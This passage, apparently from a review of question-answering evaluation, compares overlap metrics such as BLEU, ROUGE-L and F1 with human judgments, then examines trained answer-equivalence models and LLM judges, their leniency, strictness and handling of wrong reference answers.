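Two more studies looked at the output of competing systems. Yang and colleagues had people rate 2,500 answers from five systems on DuReader, a Chinese dataset of search questions. *BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) used existing judgments of 9,000 answers from a 2020 question-answering competition in which systems did not receive a passage.

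| Answers judged | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (Chen and colleagues, 2019) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 | – |
| SemEval questions without options (Chen and colleagues, 2019) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.64 | – |
| ROPES, spans (Chen and colleagues, 2019) | – | – | – | 0.59 |
| *MOCHA*, average of six datasets | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.62 | – |
| SQuAD, pairs that share words (Risch and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
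| SQuAD, pairs that share no words (Risch and colleagues) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0 |
| DuReader (Yang and colleagues) | 0.45 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 2020 competition (Scialom and Hill) | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.34 | – |

The 2019 study's correlations are based on rankings and the others on the scores themselves, so small differences between rows mean little. But BLEU comes last in nearly every row, often by a wide margin. METEOR usually does best on free-form answers, presumably because it accepts synonyms.

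The metrics did worse on the SemEval questions than on NarrativeQA. Chen and colleagues had expected this, because many of the SemEval answers share no words with the passage or the question. The metrics become less reliable as people answer more freely, which makes it harder to use the questions that spans leave out. Chen and colleagues concluded that the metrics limit the complexity of the datasets researchers can create.

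#### Is F1 good enough for spans?

Chen and colleagues also called F1 a reasonable metric for many span datasets, but they gave little evidence for this. The only span dataset in their 2019 study was ROPES, on which they said F1 performed poorly. ROPES questions often offer a choice between two similar labels, such as "tip A" and "tip B", so wrong answers tend to share words with right ones. Human raters gave about 400 of the 500 answers the lowest rating.

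The results from Risch and colleagues support the claim better, at least for SQuAD. When two answers shared any words, F1 had a correlation of 0.60 with the majority judgment, not far below the correlation of 0.68 between the two human judges.

F1 gives 0 to every pair of answers with no words in common, even if they mean the same thing. "UV" and "ultraviolet" therefore score the same as "power steering" and "air conditioning". F1 also misses partial matches. One passage gives the number of plant species in the Amazon region as both "tens of thousands" and "40,000", and the judges gave the first answer half credit against the second, while F1 gave it 0. Of the 942 pairs, 566 shared no words, but the researchers studied only a subset of SQuAD's answers, so this is not a rate for the whole dataset.

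The correlations in both of Chen and colleagues' studies also exclude answers that exactly match the reference, which an overlap metric can hardly misgrade. F1 is reasonable on SQuAD largely because good systems match a reference answer exactly more than 80% of the time.

#### Can the metrics tell a good answer from a similar bad one?

A correlation may overstate how good a metric is if most of the bad answers are obviously bad. *MOCHA* therefore includes a harder test of 200 hand-written pairs of answers that differ in one important respect, such as a negation or who did what to whom. Both answers in a pair overlap with the reference about equally, but only one is good. A metric passes if it gives the better answer the higher score, and a tie counts as half.

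BLEU-1 passed 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Averaged over the four datasets, ROUGE-L passed 54% of the time and METEOR 58%. (The paper prints different averages for these two, which don't fit its own figures.) These results show that the metrics do little better than chance at choosing between answers that use similar words. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so the results don't estimate how often the metrics go wrong in practice.

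#### Repairing the metrics

Yang and colleagues tried to repair BLEU and ROUGE-L instead of replacing them. Systems had to label each answer to a yes-or-no question as "yes", "no" or "depends". If a reference answer had the same label, the words or sequences it shared with the system's answer counted again as a bonus. For example, when asked whether skipping rope is aerobic exercise, a system gave a correct answer in which four of the six 2-grams matched, a precision of 0.67. Three of those four also appeared in a reference labeled "yes", so the adapted precision was (4 + 3) ÷ (6 + 3), or 0.78. Answers that contained the right names and numbers got a similar bonus.

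The repair raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.50 to 0.57 for ROUGE-L and from 0.45 to 0.48 for BLEU-4. These are modest gains for a method that requires annotators to label every yes-or-no reference answer and list the names and numbers that count. It also doesn't change how the metrics score synonyms and most paraphrases.

All of these studies date from 2018 to 2021, and the systems whose answers they used are obsolete. Some of the answers in *MOCHA* came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled with questions requiring common sense. *MOCHA* warned that a metric could look strong on the answers of the time and do worse once systems improved. Current models write correct answers in fluent sentences of their own, which overlap metrics handle worst. The formulas haven't changed, so the real correlations may now be lower.

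### Do the human scores repeat the SQuAD puzzle?

Human scores on NarrativeQA and MS MARCO suggest that people score lower when they can answer in their own words than when they must extract a span. We would expect the opposite if span extraction were unnatural for people, as Lai and colleagues inferred from low human scores.

| Human answers | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA test set: one person's answer against another's | 57.0 | 44.4 | 19.7 |
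| MS MARCO, ordinary answers: best of five editors | 73.7 | 51.6 | 40.5 |
| MS MARCO, rewritten answers: best of five editors | 63.0 | 52.7 | 38.2 |

ROUGE-L is similar enough to F1 for a rough comparison. Humans scored a ROUGE-L of 57.0 on NarrativeQA, lower than their F1 of 90.5% on SQuAD in the original test and 69.4% on NewsQA. Kočiský and colleagues nevertheless wrote that humans solve NarrativeQA's tasks easily. The ROUGE-L score doesn't show this, but they may well be right, since the second group of workers judged that all but 2.3% of the questions had an answer in the summary.

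The NarrativeQA test also repeats a flaw in the first SQuAD test, because people's answers were compared with only one reference answer and systems' answers with two.

Bajaj and colleagues did the opposite for MS MARCO. They had their five best editors each answer 1,427 questions and kept the answer with the highest ROUGE-L for each question. This strongly favors people. If five readers each have an independent 50% chance of matching the reference's wording, at least one will match it 97% of the time. Even so, the editors scored well below full marks.

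Both MS MARCO rows come from the same group of editors. Their ROUGE-L was 10.7 points lower against the rewritten answers, which have to make sense without the question and so can be worded in more ways. The editors presumably understood the passages just as well, so most of the drop probably comes from the change in references.

The puzzle of low human scores appears again here, which counts against the RACE paper's explanation. Low scores can't be peculiar to spans if people score no better when they write freely. The simplest explanation is that all these tests compare wording, and people's wording varies more when nothing restricts it. If so, the span format kept human scores up by limiting how two correct answers could differ.

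Overlap metrics can even score copied text above human answers. Kočiský and colleagues wrote a program that looked at the reference answer and picked the most similar span of the same length from the summary. It scored higher than people on all four of their metrics, with a ROUGE-L of 59.9. The program had an unfair advantage because it saw the reference answer, and it had two references to match, but a metric that ranks copied fragments above people's own answers can't be measuring the quality of free-form answers very well. The team seems to have seen this problem, since it added a second task to measure reading separately from the ability to write an answer. In that task, systems rank the answers to all the questions about a story.

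Bajaj and colleagues reported that machines passed the official human score on version 1.1 of MS MARCO in about 15 months, a quick win like the one on SQuAD. Because the metrics mark down correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, this result is no better evidence of superhuman reading than the SQuAD headlines were.

### Why do researchers still use them?

Papineni (2002) described BLEU as "cheap, fast, and good", and all these metrics are certainly cheap and fast. A program can grade 10,000 answers in seconds. Human judgment costs far more, about $6,000 for *MOCHA*, and people have to judge new answers for every new system. Scialom and Hill add that human evaluations are hard to replicate. An F1 score, by contrast, stays the same as long as the answers, references and program do, and anyone can check it by hand.

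The metrics work poorly for grading a single answer but better for comparing systems, because a test contains many questions and some of the errors cancel out. Yang and colleagues measured this by scoring each of their five systems on batches of 30 questions. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.50 on single answers to 0.76 on batches for ROUGE-L, and from 0.45 to 0.68 for BLEU-4. SQuAD's test set has thousands of questions, so random errors should matter even less there.

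Errors cancel out only if they affect all the systems about equally. That is a fair assumption for systems that select short spans from the same passage, because they can't write "thankful" where the passage has "grateful" or add "according to the article" unless the passage contains those words. They may differ in where they start and end an answer, but training on the same reference answers reduces this. F1 was probably adequate for ranking the SQuAD systems of 2016 to 2021, except when the leaders were a fraction of a point apart.

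The assumption fails when one system selects spans and another writes sentences, or when two language models differ in how much explanation they add. The wordier system then loses points on every question, and adding questions doesn't fix this. Developers can tell a model to answer as briefly as possible, but its score then depends partly on how well it follows that instruction.

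## What grades free-form answers better, and how far can it be trusted?

A teacher marking a reading test judges whether a pupil's answer is as good as the one in the mark scheme, however the pupil phrased it, rather than counting the words the two answers share. Researchers have tried to automate that judgment by training a small model on pairs of answers that people have already compared, or by prompting a large language model with a description of the task.

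### Training a model to compare answers

Risch and colleagues used their 942 pairs of SQuAD answers to test SAS, a metric they proposed as a replacement for F1. SAS feeds both answers together into a neural network trained to rate how similar two sentences are. On pairs with no words in common, where F1 is always 0, the correlation between SAS and human judgments was 0.56. On pairs that shared some words, the correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.60 for F1.

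Similarity is an imperfect measure of correctness, though, because dissimilar answers such as "Edinburgh" and "Scottish Parliament building" can both be right. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) points out that human labels on SQuAD answers record whether two answers are alike, while those on another dataset, NQ-open, record whether an answer is true. Similarity is also symmetric, but grading should depend on which answer is the reference. A reply of "rain" leaves out something important if the reference answer is "infrequent rain", whereas a reply that describes the location may improve on a reference answer of "location".

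Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, therefore asked whether one answer could stand in for another. Their raters saw a SQuAD passage, a question, a reference answer and a system's answer that did not match it exactly. They then answered up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the second answer completely different from the first?
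2. Would it convey at least the same information to the person asking, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

An answer counts as equivalent if the rater says no to the first question and yes to the second. Raters use the last two questions to record what is wrong with answers that fail. The team collected 23,260 ratings, and two raters of the same example agreed 92% of the time.

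They used 9,090 of the ratings to train BEM, a version of the BERT language model that predicts the rater's verdict. BEM takes the system's answer, the reference answer and the question, and returns a score that the researchers convert into a yes or no. On new examples, its verdicts matched people's 89.7% of the time. Verdicts based on F1 matched 76.0% of the time when the researchers accepted any answer scoring at least 0.5, and 82.9% with a cut-off tuned on the training data.

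BEM does not take the passage as input. Adding the question to the two answers raised its accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7% in one comparison, because the question can show which words matter. When a question asks what types of teachers are retiring, "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers". Adding the passage as well lowered accuracy to 89.5%. Bulian and colleagues estimated that only 2% to 3% of examples needed the passage, too few for the model to learn from.

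They also regraded three systems on SQuAD's development set. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of inexact answers that people accepted.

| System | EM | F1 | BEM | Human judgment | Inexact answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6% | 80.8% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 41% |
| XLNet | 88.6% | 94.2% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 71% |
| LUKE | 89.8% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 68% |

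About seven in ten of the answers from LUKE and XLNet, the two stronger systems, that failed exact match were as good as the reference answer, but most of BiDAF's were not. LUKE leads XLNet by 0.8 points on F1 but by only 0.1 in human judgment, which is within the margin of error. LUKE seems to have matched the annotators' wording better than XLNet without being better at finding the right answer.

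BEM also depends less on the number of reference answers. When each question has only one reference answer, LUKE's F1 falls by 7.7 points and its BEM score by 4.1.

### Asking a large language model

Overlap metrics became a more urgent problem when systems began to write their answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) documented this change in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, using systems that are now obsolete. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-open, a dataset of real Google searches that supplies no passages. Two people judged every answer, and a third settled disagreements.

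OpenAI's InstructGPT, given no example answers, scored 12.6% on exact match (EM), but people judged 71.4% of its answers correct. The correct answers that failed EM were typically full sentences, such as one saying that Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 when the reference answer was "1995". A second version, given 64 sample questions and answers, ranked eleventh out of twelve by EM and first by human judgment.

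Word matching sometimes ranks systems in the same order as human judges. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems on two datasets. Word matching and human judgment produced the same ranking on one dataset but put every system in a different position on the other.

Kamalloo and colleagues also tried an LLM judge, a large language model asked to decide whether an answer is correct. Their very short prompt gave the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, followed by "Is candidate correct?" Later versions usually add marking criteria and a few worked examples, and tell the model to return one of two labels. In one of the examples Ho and colleagues used, the reference answer is "1909" and a whole sentence ending in that year is labeled correct. In another, a birthday with the wrong month and year is labeled incorrect.

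The judge's ranking of the 12 systems was much closer to the human ranking than EM's was. Kendall's tau was 0.75 for the judge, 0.70 for BEM, 0.37 for F1 and 0.23 for EM.

But unlike word matching, a model judge may accept invented details in a long answer because it recognizes the topic. People rejected 86 of InstructGPT's answers, and 47 of those contained unsupported claims. When InstructGPT was also the judge, it accepted 30 of those 47. BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9, so better models were already making this mistake less often.

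### How closely do judges agree with people?

Ho and colleagues did the most detailed study for questions that come with a passage. They used 4,193 questions from four datasets: DROP, HotpotQA, the similar 2WikiMultiHopQA, and Quoref, which tests whether a reader can work out who or what a word refers to. Eight language models answered the questions and three others judged the answers. To check the judges, two of the researchers labeled 1,288 answers by hand.

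| Grader | Average correlation with human judgment |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| F1, counting 0.5 or more as correct | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 |

The best judge did well on numbers (0.90) and names (0.86) but badly on job titles (0.35). In one case, the reference answer was "actor" and a model wrote "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The judge accepted this, but the human annotator did not. The job-title figure comes from only nine questions, but the difficulty is likely to be general, because when an answer lists several things, someone has to decide how many extra or missing items to tolerate.

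A judge might also favor its own answers. Ho and colleagues counted the cases in which a model accepted its own answer and all six other judges rejected it. For three of the four models they checked, this happened in less than 1% of the answers that failed exact match, and they concluded that there was no self-preference. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, at 5.8%. That could be self-preference, or this small model could be lenient with everyone's answers, and the count can't distinguish between these explanations.

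The gap between 0.85 and 0.22 probably makes word matching look worse than it is on SQuAD, partly because the answering models tended to add words. On DROP, one of them had an exact-match score of 0.1%, while the best judge accepted 60.6% of its inexact answers. Systems that select spans have this problem to a lesser degree.

Second, the correlation depends on the F1 cut-off the researchers chose. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.45, and they did not test lower values.

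Third, the hand-labeled sample seems unusual. It contained no exact matches from Llama 3.1 70B, although 61.0% of that model's answers matched exactly on Quoref and 34.2% did on DROP. A random sample of this size would almost certainly have included dozens. The questions may have come from those this model missed, which would leave out many answers that EM and F1 grade correctly.

Only one of the two annotators labeled any given answer, though they could discuss doubtful cases, so the study did not measure how often people would disagree. The ranking of the graders still seems reliable, because even the weakest judge beat F1 at every cut-off tested.

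Other studies find a smaller advantage for LLM judges when the answers are short. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) introduced 9,045 questions that ask a model to list three to ten facts from memory. It paired each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the reference list, then asked a judge about each pair. The judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items, compared with 89.3% for a rule that accepted any item with a ROUGE score of at least 0.5. Both figures are high partly because most of the items were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with people roughly 70% of the time.

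*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) similarly puts ROUGE-L with a cut-off of only 0.1 in the same top group as two language models, and exact match in the bottom group. A forgiving overlap rule can apparently do well when wrong answers rarely share words with right ones. It would fail on pairs such as "in March 1996" and "in March 1969", where a judge should be more useful.

Grading this way need not take much compute. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran replaced their judge, which has about 120 billion parameters, with one of 4 billion, and individual answers ranked in nearly the same order. Grading the same answers five times changed a model's overall score by less than 0.2 points out of 100. *PEDANTS* (2024) reports that a small trained model can agree with people about as well as GPT-4 does. It also found that Prometheus 2, a language model trained specifically for grading, using long reference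 answers, often failed on simple cases. For example, it marked "No." wrong when the reference answer was "No".

### What kinds of mistakes do judges make?

A 90% agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes are mostly lenient or mostly strict. If they are mostly lenient, scores will be too high, and systems that write vague or padded answers may gain the most.

Several studies do find that model judges are lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges on tasks such as mathematics and general reasoning. The best three accepted a wrong answer in 60% to 65% of their errors. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember users, researchers sorted judges' errors by hand. In 32 of 96 errors, DeepSeek-R1 judged a wrong answer favorably, and in only one did it mark a correct answer as wrong. A second judge, POLLUX, rarely called wrong answers correct but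 often described them as merely containing too much information.

Judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between a judge and human evaluators on Korean legal questions. When the reference answer was brief, the judge tended to penalize more detailed replies that the evaluators accepted. It also passed some generic answers that left out a necessary name. Whether the errors are too strict or too lenient therefore depends on the judge and on how the reference answers are written, so a correction worked out on one test may not suit another.

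The wording of the instructions makes a fairly small difference, at least for strong judges. Ho and colleagues tried five versions, and the best judge's correlation with people stayed between 0.85 and 0.91, while the weakest judge's ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. The top two judges did best without the passage, as BEM had. Comparing two short answers is much easier than reading the text, and the extra material seems to interfere.

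A panel of judges guards against grading errors only if the judges make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a specialized grading model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer. These were the model's most confident errors, and the task was scoring text against a list of criteria, so the overlap may be smaller for short answers. Still, a unanimous panel is weaker evidence of a correct grade than it appears.

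All these findings depend on someone having checked the judge against people. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* found that researchers rarely do.

### What if the reference answer is wrong?

Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions for their human check, then dropped 39 (19.5%) because the reference answer was wrong. The correlation of 0.85 therefore measures the judge's performance only on questions with correct reference answers.

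A judge that follows the reference answers perfectly will still give wrong scores if those answers are wrong. If 19.5% of a test's reference answers were wrong, a perfect reader would score about 80%, because the judge would reject its correct answers to those questions. A system could score higher only by reproducing the mistakes, perhaps because it had learned the annotators' habits or seen the answers in training.

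The true rate in these four datasets may be lower. If the sample did come from questions that a strong model was marked wrong on, it would contain too many bad reference answers, because good answers are often marked wrong when the reference is bad.

Error rates in other datasets vary widely. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) reports that people judged only 73.5% of MS MARCO's reference answers correct, about two points more than for the best system's answers, which were judged the same way. The researchers inspected 30 of the rejected reference answers and confirmed that about 95% were wrong. By contrast, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found errors in only 8 of 481 audited questions, or 1.7%. At least three people had checked every item in that dataset, and the team had discarded a tenth of the original questions.

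Early judges seldom noticed and overruled a bad reference answer, though a capable judge perhaps could. Kamalloo and colleagues gave the example of a question about Mexico's largest ethnic group, where the reference answer was "K'iche" but the correct answer was "Mestizos". Their judges did hardly better than exact match on ambiguous questions and on questions with wrong reference answers.

Some later judges readily overrule reference answers, which causes a different problem. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference. A judge that followed the instructions would accept an answer that matched the false reference and reject the true one. The table shows some results for science questions, the dataset on which most judges did worst, with each correct answer replaced by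 a random one of the same type.

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference answer | Accuracy with a false one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers in this test should pass, so a judge that rejected all of them would score 50%. GPT-4o scored about the same. Its accuracy also fell when the false answer was plausible, but by less. The cause seems to be a conflict with the model's prior knowledge, because the effect almost vanished when the replacement was the judge's own answer to the question.

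Better instructions helped only a little. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues concluded that the weakness is fundamental and does not go away in larger models. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset in their tests, which suggests that newer models may have largely overcome it.

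This matters especially for reading tests, because the right answer is the one given in the passage, even if the passage is fictional, outdated or wrong. A judge that relies on its own knowledge would penalize a careful reader of an old news story. It would also be a poor choice for grading a test like MemoReason, whose passages contain invented facts.

A judge that always follows the reference answer repeats the annotators' mistakes, but if it can overrule the reference, the score depends on what the judge itself counts as correct. No rule about how much to trust the reference solves both problems, and the choice is sometimes hard even for people. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error. For the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", the judge ignored the reference answer and accepted a good answer to a more obvious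 reading of the question. The researchers admitted that this answer was hard to fault. It is safer to correct the reference answers before grading.

### Has anyone regraded people's own answers?

Rajpurkar et al. (SQuAD) and Trischler et al. (NewsQA) both attributed low human scores largely to wording. The direct test would be to have someone judge people's answers by meaning, but nobody appears to have published one for either dataset.

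Risch and colleagues came closest to calculating a new human score, but they chose only pairs of human answers that differed and used them to compare metrics. Bulian and colleagues regraded only machine answers.

Their results allow a rough estimate of the human score. The original crowdworkers failed to match a reference answer exactly on 19.7% of SQuAD questions. If people accepted those answers as often as they accepted BiDAF's inexact answers, the human score would rise from 80.3% to about 88%. At LUKE's rate, it would be about 94%. LUKE's rate probably gives the better estimate, because LUKE's inexact answers had an average F1 of 0.51, almost the same as the crowdworkers' 0.52.

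For NewsQA, the same two rates would raise the human score from 46.5% to between 68% and 83%. This guess is much weaker because NewsQA's answers are longer and the rates come from systems answering questions on Wikipedia. People's inexact answers might be acceptable more often than any system's.

A real test on SQuAD would take little effort, because the development set's human answers are public. It would have to regrade the systems' answers as well as the people's, since comparing people's regraded answers with a system's EM score would be unfair to the system, just as the 2018 headlines were unfair to people.

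### Better marking of the same questions

Grading by meaning can keep disagreements about where an answer starts and ends from affecting the score, but a system that finds the right answer through a shortcut still gets full marks. No grading method can show whether a reader knows something the questions don't cover.

With an LLM judge, designers of new tests have less reason to adopt rules like NewsQA's ban on most "how" and "why" questions. A test could now ask readers to explain a character's motive or summarize an argument in their own words.

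The evidence for trusting judges is weakest for questions that need long or multi-part answers. Bulian and colleagues limited BEM to short answers and warned that equivalence between long ones is harder to determine. Ho and colleagues found problems when an answer contained several job titles. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had to split each list into single items because judgments of whole lists agreed poorly with human judgments. An explanation also has parts, such as a cause, a result and the link between them, but they aren't already separated like items in a list. Anyone testing explanations will probably have to decide in advance which parts a good answer needs, then check the judge against people on each one.
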